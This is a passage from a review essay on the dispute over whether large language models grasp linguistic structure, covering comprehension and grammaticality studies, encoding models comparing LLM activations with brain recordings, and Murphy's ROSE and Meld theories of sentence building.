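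Murphy does not appear to have replied to Lupyan in print. His 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald still cites the o3-mini study as evidence that LLMs miss the principles of linguistic structure.

### Questions about meaning

Dentella and colleagues had tried to avoid this objection in their earlier study by asking about meaning instead of grammaticality. Critics had already said that judging grammaticality is a special skill that a model might lack. In a typical item, the researchers gave the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. They put such questions to seven models and 400 people, repeated them to see whether the answers changed, and collected 26,680 responses.

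The seven models together scored no better than chance, while people got about 90% right. But the models varied widely. ChatGPT-4 scored 83%, and Llama 2 and Falcon scored 66%. To show that even the best model fell short, the researchers compared ChatGPT-4 with the best people, 51 of whom made no mistakes. It would have been fairer to compare it with the average person, who scored only about seven points higher.

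Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, gave the questions to 120 new people. Mahowald, one of the authors, is on the other side of the dispute from Murphy. People who could reread the statements scored 85%, and those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared scored 73%. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly. The models may have seen the questions in training, since they had been public for some time, but people no longer outperform the best models on this test.

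Rakshit and colleagues also found problems with the original marking. They asked new raters to check 840 of the models' longer answers. At least 80% of the raters thought that 191 answers marked wrong were right, and that 54 marked right were wrong. In one case, a model was told, among other things, that Molly had laughed at Andrew. It answered that yes, someone had laughed at Andrew, and this was marked wrong.

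Llama 2's written answers also did not reflect all of its knowledge. Only 66% of them were right, but when Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No", the correct answer was more probable on every question.

They also asked people to rate new versions of the difficult sentences that Murphy's group has used to test models. People disagreed with the linguists' verdicts on six of the seven sentences. GPT-4o's ratings resembled those of ordinary people, but when the researchers told it to answer as a generative syntactician, it agreed with the linguists on five of the seven. Seven sentences is a very small sample, but the result suggests that when a model gives the "wrong" answer about grammaticality, it may be giving the one most English speakers would give.

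Many of the original comprehension errors, by people as well as models, involved actions that are usually mutual. For example, if Molly kissed Donna, was Molly kissed? The official answer was no, because the text did not mention Donna kissing Molly. Kisses are often returned, but people who inferred this and answered yes were marked wrong.

Members of the group have since made nearly the opposite complaint. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, including Leivada and Günther but not Murphy, tested 25 models and 313 people on sentences with "if". In one item, Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. People tend to infer that Paul did not get the money, although logically he could have earned it by cooking dinner. Some models followed the logic perfectly but missed this inference,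 which counted against them.

Both kinds of error could be real, since a good reader knows when to infer and when not to. But Morosi and colleagues describe LLMs as "accurate semantic operators", and suggest that they may have acquired formal linguistic competence but still lack the ability to use language in context as people do. Five months earlier, Leivada and Günther had co-authored a paper denying that LLMs had formal competence.

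### Murphy and Marcus

Murphy and Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued in their 2022 essay *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know* that language models lacked reference, cognitive models and compositionality. Reference is the connection between words and things in the world. A cognitive model is a picture of who and what is involved in a situation, which listeners update as they hear more. Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, so that "the cat is on the mat" differs from "the mat is on the cat".

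They illustrated compositionality with pictures. A language model's grasp of meaning is hard to inspect, but an image generator's output shows how it interpreted a sentence. With Leivada, they asked DALL-E Mini, a small image generator, for a bowl with more cucumbers than tomatoes, and it usually drew only cucumbers. For "The man is eating a sandwich and the woman an apple", it often put the apple in the man's mouth. In 2023 the three published *DALL·E 2 fails to reliably capture common syntactic processes*, a study of a stronger system. These were real failures, but they are indirect evidence about LLMs because an image generator has to draw as well as read. The examples in the essay also had no scores or human comparison.

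Marcus and Murphy predicted in the essay that unless researchers found a way to combine LLMs tightly with reference and cognitive models, the field would "hit a dead end", especially in understanding long texts and events that unfold over time. They also expected the problem of misinformation to remain unsolved.

Forecasts like this are central to Marcus's work, which is largely about what AI products can do and whether people should trust them. Leivada (2025) cites his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* for the view that AI systems produce text without regard for whether it is true. Murphy mostly writes about how to explain human language, and his argument there does not depend on how well a product works. But he has made such forecasts too. The o3-mini paper, which he co-wrote with Marcus, says that deep learning is "hitting a wall" in combining meanings, and that more computing power alone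 will not easily solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues recommend a return to explicit structure, perhaps in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbols and rules.

### From grammar to capability

Leivada comes close to arguing that if LLMs lack human grammar, there must be much they will never be able to do. In a summary of the comprehension study, she writes that intelligence and reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference".

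By late 2026 this looks wrong, at least about reasoning. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers had looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. The forecast about long texts also looks wrong, because Claude has done work that a system that lost track of them could not have done. Jarred Sumner (July 2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

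Marcus and Murphy were more accurate about misinformation. In November 2026 NPR reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Marcus and Murphy could also say that their forecast was conditional, and that developers escaped the dead end by adding tools and new kinds of training to plain text prediction. That is a fair defence of the 2022 essay, but it doesn't support Leivada's word "cannot", because these systems still learn statistically.

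Lupyan et al. (2026) suggest in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* why language models might learn so much from text. Languages contain concepts that many generations have worked out, so a powerful enough learner that studies language also learns a compressed model of the world. If so, the cognitive models that Marcus and Murphy found missing in 2022 could develop through training, without anyone designing them.

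These results don't show that LLMs explain human language. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but its workings don't explain how children learn multiplication. Resnik (2026) similarly considers language models good candidates as tools but not as models of human cognition. Both he and Murphy could accept every result above without changing their minds.

The physics result bears on Murphy's narrower claim about grammatical knowledge. GPT-6 Astra had to read the research problem correctly to solve it, so it must have worked out who did what to what in some fairly complicated sentences. It may not have done this the way people do. To find out, researchers have to compare what happens inside the model with what happens in a person's brain.

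## Evidence from the brain

Researchers usually compare an LLM with a brain by building an encoding model, a statistical model that predicts a person's brain activity from features of what they hear or read. Murphy and his opponents agree that LLMs often supply good features for this, but disagree about what a good prediction shows.

### How an encoding model works

People listen to a story while researchers record their brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole brain but is slow, because it tracks blood flow. Electrodes that surgeons have implanted in epilepsy patients are much faster but cover only a few places. The researchers then follow these steps:

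1. They give the same story to an LLM and save its activations for each word. This list of hundreds or thousands of numbers is the word's embedding.
2. Using part of the story, they find the weights that best turn the embeddings into the recorded activity.
3. They use those weights to predict the activity for the rest of the story.
4. They report the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activity.

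The prediction is only a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding:

predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

Researchers keep this step simple so that the useful information has to come from the LLM. Thousands of weights could easily fit noise, so the researchers test the weights on words they did not use to find them.

A small invented example shows how two very different systems can get the same score. One system counts the words it has heard. The other builds a tree, and its activation is ten times the number of phrases currently open. They both process the sentence [Mary [thinks [John [sleeps]]]] while an electrode records a listener's brain:

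| | Mary | thinks | John | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tree builder | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Recorded activity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Multiplying the word counter's activation by 2 and adding 1 gives the recorded activity exactly, as does multiplying the tree builder's activation by 0.2 and adding 1. For a new sentence, [Ann [says [Tom [lies]]]], both systems therefore predict 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the electrode records 3.2, 4.6, 7.4 and 8.8, both systems' predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the recording, even though the word counter uses no grammar.

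Brain recordings can distinguish the word counter from the tree builder, but only on sentences where their predictions differ. In one such sentence, about a boy, the word counter has reached 5 by "dreams" and predicts 11. The tree builder has closed the phrases about the boy, has only two left open, and predicts 5.

### The case for LLMs as models of the brain

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase and colleagues argue that LLMs and brains both represent sound, grammar and meaning together in patterns of activity spread over many units, rather than in separate modules. They also argue that both learn by using context to predict what comes next.

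Some of their best evidence comes from brain activity recorded with implanted electrodes during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Goldstein and colleagues used embeddings from Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, to predict this activity as people spoke and listened. The embeddings predicted it far better than labels for speech sounds or parts of speech did. Embeddings of the sound worked best in sensory and motor areas, and embeddings of the words worked best in higher language areas.

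Part-of-speech labels are a weak baseline, though, because "dog" and "justice" get the same label, while their embeddings also reflect what the words mean. In an fMRI study more relevant to grammar, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues found that the way an older language model, BERT, combines words in context predicted brain activity much better than grammatical links between words did. But BERT's way of combining words also carries information about meaning, so this comparison doesn't isolate grammar either. Nastase and colleagues doubt that anyone should expect to isolate it, because recent studies find that grammar and meaning affect the same areas across the whole language network.

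There is also evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Researchers can use a word's embedding to predict a listener's brain activity before the word starts. They can still do this after removing very predictable word pairs and the influence of the preceding words' embeddings, although what this early activity represents is disputed.

Nastase and colleagues write that a good encoding score does not, on its own, demonstrate that the brain has "a similar architecture or algorithm". Besides the gap in training data, they list large differences between LLMs and people. An LLM has exact access to thousands of earlier words, while people have to condense what they hear as they go. Most LLMs also lack anything like the brain's rhythms, which are central to Murphy's theory.

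### Murphy's reply

In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy writes that this caution "sits uneasily" with Nastase and colleagues' conclusion, which calls the LLM a "fully mechanistic model". The phrase could mean that an LLM is a mechanism that processes language or that it models the brain's mechanism. The first is certainly true, and researchers can inspect every number in an LLM, but that does not establish the second. Nastase and colleagues also write that the success of LLMs is "rooted in the same computational principles that govern biological brains". Murphy is right that encoding scores cannot establish this.

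Nastase and colleagues apply much the same standard as Murphy when they discuss what happens inside LLMs. They warn that although researchers can recover something like a syntax tree from an LLM's activations, this does not mean that the tree drives the model's computations. By the same reasoning, being able to predict brain activity from an LLM's activations does not mean that the brain computes as the LLM does.

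Murphy divides the problem into logical, causal and computational underdetermination. Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits rival theories equally well. Each of the three kinds matches a familiar difficulty with encoding studies.

The logical difficulty is that a theory can make a correct prediction and still be wrong, as the word counter shows.

Brain recordings show which activity accompanies a sentence, but not what that activity causes. Researchers can learn more by changing the activity. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a vision experiment in which leading AI models seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers then used each model to design images meant to control how strongly neurons fired, and showed them to monkeys. The models differed in how well their images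 controlled the neurons. This supports Murphy's point about prediction, but it also shows a way to choose between models that predict equally well.

Computational underdetermination is a problem even when researchers can see everything inside a system. Nastase and colleagues say that LLMs do not implement linguistic rules. Yet *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that symbolic structures can replace the vectors inside an LLM and leave its behaviour largely unchanged. If it is hard to tell whether an LLM uses symbols, it will be much harder to tell whether a brain does. The paper's result is also awkward for Murphy, because an LLM that contains symbolic structure is more like a grammar than he suggests.

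Murphy accepts that alignment can still help rule out mechanisms. In the invented example, a recording of 5 at "dreams" would be strong evidence against the word counter. Nastase and colleagues likewise say stronger claims need experiments designed to separate competing models. The two sides are therefore closer on method than their conclusions suggest. Neuroscientists more generally are divided about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain brains, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November.

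### What the scores reflect

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, asked whether LLMs predict brain activity better than deliberately bad substitutes. The substitutes included random numbers of the same length as the real embedding, and the real embeddings shifted in time so they no longer matched the words people were hearing. If a substitute predicts just as well, the LLM's score does not show that the model has captured anything about those words.

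Jia made 414 such comparisons using recordings from three datasets. The LLM improved on a simple baseline in 196 of them, but it never beat both the baseline and the best substitute. Jia also applied stricter tests, such as whether removing a particular kind of information from the LLM's features made the expected predictions worse. None of the 146 final verdicts supported alignment.

These results are less damaging than they look, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation to begin with. In most cases, there was hardly any successful prediction to explain away. Also, 378 of the comparisons came from a single dataset. Jia did check whether the tests could detect real structure. In one dataset they mostly did, with one recording of brain activity passing as a model of another in 744 of 864 comparisons. But in a dataset of people listening to a podcast, one listener's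 brain activity did not reliably pass as a model of another's, so an LLM's failure on that test is not very informative. Jia concludes that prediction scores are not enough to establish that LLMs align with brains, but leaves open whether they can.

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, got much better predictions than Jia did from two of the same sources. They studied nine people with a total of 1,330 electrodes who heard a 30-minute podcast, patients with electrodes who watched the film *Cars 2*, and eight people who heard stories during fMRI. They kept only the recording sites where an LLM's embeddings predicted activity better than chance, which may partly explain why their results differ.

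They then asked how much of the embedding the prediction needs. Their method finds the few combinations of the embedding's numbers that are most useful for predicting brain activity, and discards the rest. They reached the full score with only 1–3% as many combinations as the embedding has numbers. In GPT-J, one of the models they tested, each word's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so 1% is about 41. For the podcast, about 20 combinations were enough on average.

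When Paris and Finn instead kept the combinations that varied most within the LLM, they generally needed hundreds to predict equally well. The useful combinations also worked for people whose recordings weren't used to find them, and partly carried over from one dataset to another.

The finding about new listeners supports Nastase and colleagues, because it suggests that the LLM has picked up something people's brains have in common. But with so few dimensions involved, even a perfect encoding score would leave most of what the LLM represents untested, which supports Murphy's case. The other 97% of the LLM may still resemble the brain, since half an hour of noisy recordings may be too little to reveal finer similarities.

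It therefore matters which information the prediction uses. AlKhamissi (2025) measured the alignment between LLMs and brains at many points while models trained on up to about 300 billion tokens (word pieces), to test whether it is linked mainly to formal competence (knowledge of the rules of a language) or functional competence (which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world). Alignment tracked formal competence more closely. This is some evidence that the overlap between LLMs and brains involves grammar, though two things can improve together during training without one depending on the other.

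An fMRI study in the journal *eLife* provides contrary evidence. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language*, reports that LLMs organised sentence meanings differently from people when the meaning depended on word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model can't tell them apart from the word meanings alone. This is the right kind of test because a system that tracks structure should handle such sentences differently from one that tracks only words.

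The result is good evidence for Murphy's claim about the brain, but weaker evidence that LLMs do not represent who bit whom. An LLM could represent this in a small part of its embedding while the rest mostly reflects the words themselves. Paris and Finn's results make this quite plausible, since what varies most in an LLM is not what best predicts brain activity.

### ROSE and the recordings

Murphy also has a theory of how the brain builds sentences, which he calls ROSE, for representation, operation, structure and encoding. He describes it as "explicit, causal-mechanistic, falsifiable". Representations are the basic features of words, and operations turn them into units that the brain can combine. Structure groups those units into phrases, and encoding holds the result in a temporary workspace.

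The theory links these components to brain rhythms, in which the activity of many neurons rises and falls together. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production* (2026) explains that in ROSE, some rhythms handle the content of words and the operations on it, while others handle structure and its encoding. The rhythms also interact. For example, a fast rhythm may grow stronger whenever a slow one reaches a certain point in its cycle. Murphy argues that some of these interactions have the algebraic properties that syntax needs.

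In 2022 Murphy and colleagues reported recordings from patients with implanted electrodes who heard adjective-noun phrases and versions with one made-up word. At the back of the temporal lobe, some sites responded to the combining of words, while nearby sites responded to whether the words were real. This is a finer division than Nastase and colleagues' account would suggest. But combining an adjective with a noun also combines their meanings, so the sites that responded to combining words may not have been responding to grammar alone.

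*High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases*, by another group, addressed a different confound, the sound of the words. In Italian, "la porta" can mean "the door" or "brings her", depending on the rest of the sentence. The researchers played such phrases to epilepsy patients and found that fast brain activity (150–300 Hz) differed between noun phrases and verb phrases that sounded identical. The difference appeared in several areas of both hemispheres. The sound of the phrases cannot explain it, but their meanings could, because those also differed.

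Neither experiment tests ROSE as a whole. They show that brain activity changes when people combine words or hear a different kind of phrase, which most theories of language would predict. An LLM would also represent the two uses of "la porta" differently. To support ROSE in particular, researchers would need to show that the interactions between rhythms carry the structure of a sentence, and that disrupting those interactions impairs people's grasp of that structure.

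### Meld

Murphy (2026), in *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*, starts from the other end. Instead of asking which model best predicts brain activity, he asks what any mechanism must be able to do if it is to build sentences. He lists five properties, all of which come from Merge or from the way generative linguists use it:

- **Grouping matters.** "Old [men and women]" must differ from "[old men] and women". Simple addition fails this test, because (1 + 1) + 2 equals 1 + (1 + 2).
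- **Order does not matter.** Combining A with B must give the same result as combining B with A, because Merge forms unordered sets.
- **Results can be reused.** The mechanism must be able to combine a phrase it has already built with something else.
- **Parts remain accessible.** The speaker must be able to get at a piece of a finished structure, for instance to move "is" in a question.
- **The workspace changes in an orderly way.** Each step must lead from one permitted set of words and phrases to another.

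Murphy then simulated mechanisms that might meet these requirements. One was a corrected version of a proposal by the mathematician Matilde Marcolli and the linguist Robert Berwick. Such mathematical work, including *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces* (2025), reproduces the algebra of Merge with a special kind of averaging. In Murphy's simulations, the corrected version kept track of grouping only within a narrow range of settings.

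He proposes an alternative called Meld. In Meld, two populations of neurons, one for each part of a phrase, send signals through shared synapses to the same place. The combined response is smaller than the sum of the separate responses, and it levels off as the signals get stronger.

A simplified formula shows why levelling off helps. Suppose that combining x and y gives (x + y) / (1 + x + y). This is not Murphy's own equation, but it has the same general shape. Swapping x and y makes no difference. Grouping does, as the numbers 1, 1 and 2 show:

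- [1 1] 2 gives 2/3 for the first pair, and then 8/11, or about 0.73.
- 1 [1 2] gives 3/4 for the second pair, and then 7/11, or about 0.64.

The final number therefore depends on the bracketing. In Murphy's simulations, Meld preserved all five properties and recovered the hierarchical structure at every depth he tested. He predicts that brains use Meld but has not shown it, and he makes two more specific predictions. The number of independent ways in which a population's activity varies should differ between alternative bracketings of the same words. The response to a phrase should also depend on how much the activity for its two parts differs.

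In the simulations, Murphy could also read off the bracketing most accurately from mechanisms that his list of properties rules out. He concludes that decoding accuracy cannot show which mechanism is correct. This is a strong point against relying on accuracy scores, but the list depends on Merge being the right account of syntax, which is still in dispute.

Meld also overlaps with Nastase and colleagues' view. It represents phrases in populations of neurons, and it works by summing inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the total, as artificial neural networks do. Murphy disagrees with them about whether those populations must obey the algebra of Merge, and brain recordings could help settle this. Researchers could play people "old men and women" in stories that make clear whether the women are old too, and check whether brain activity differs between the two readings as Meld predicts.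 They could then check whether an LLM's embeddings predict the same difference.
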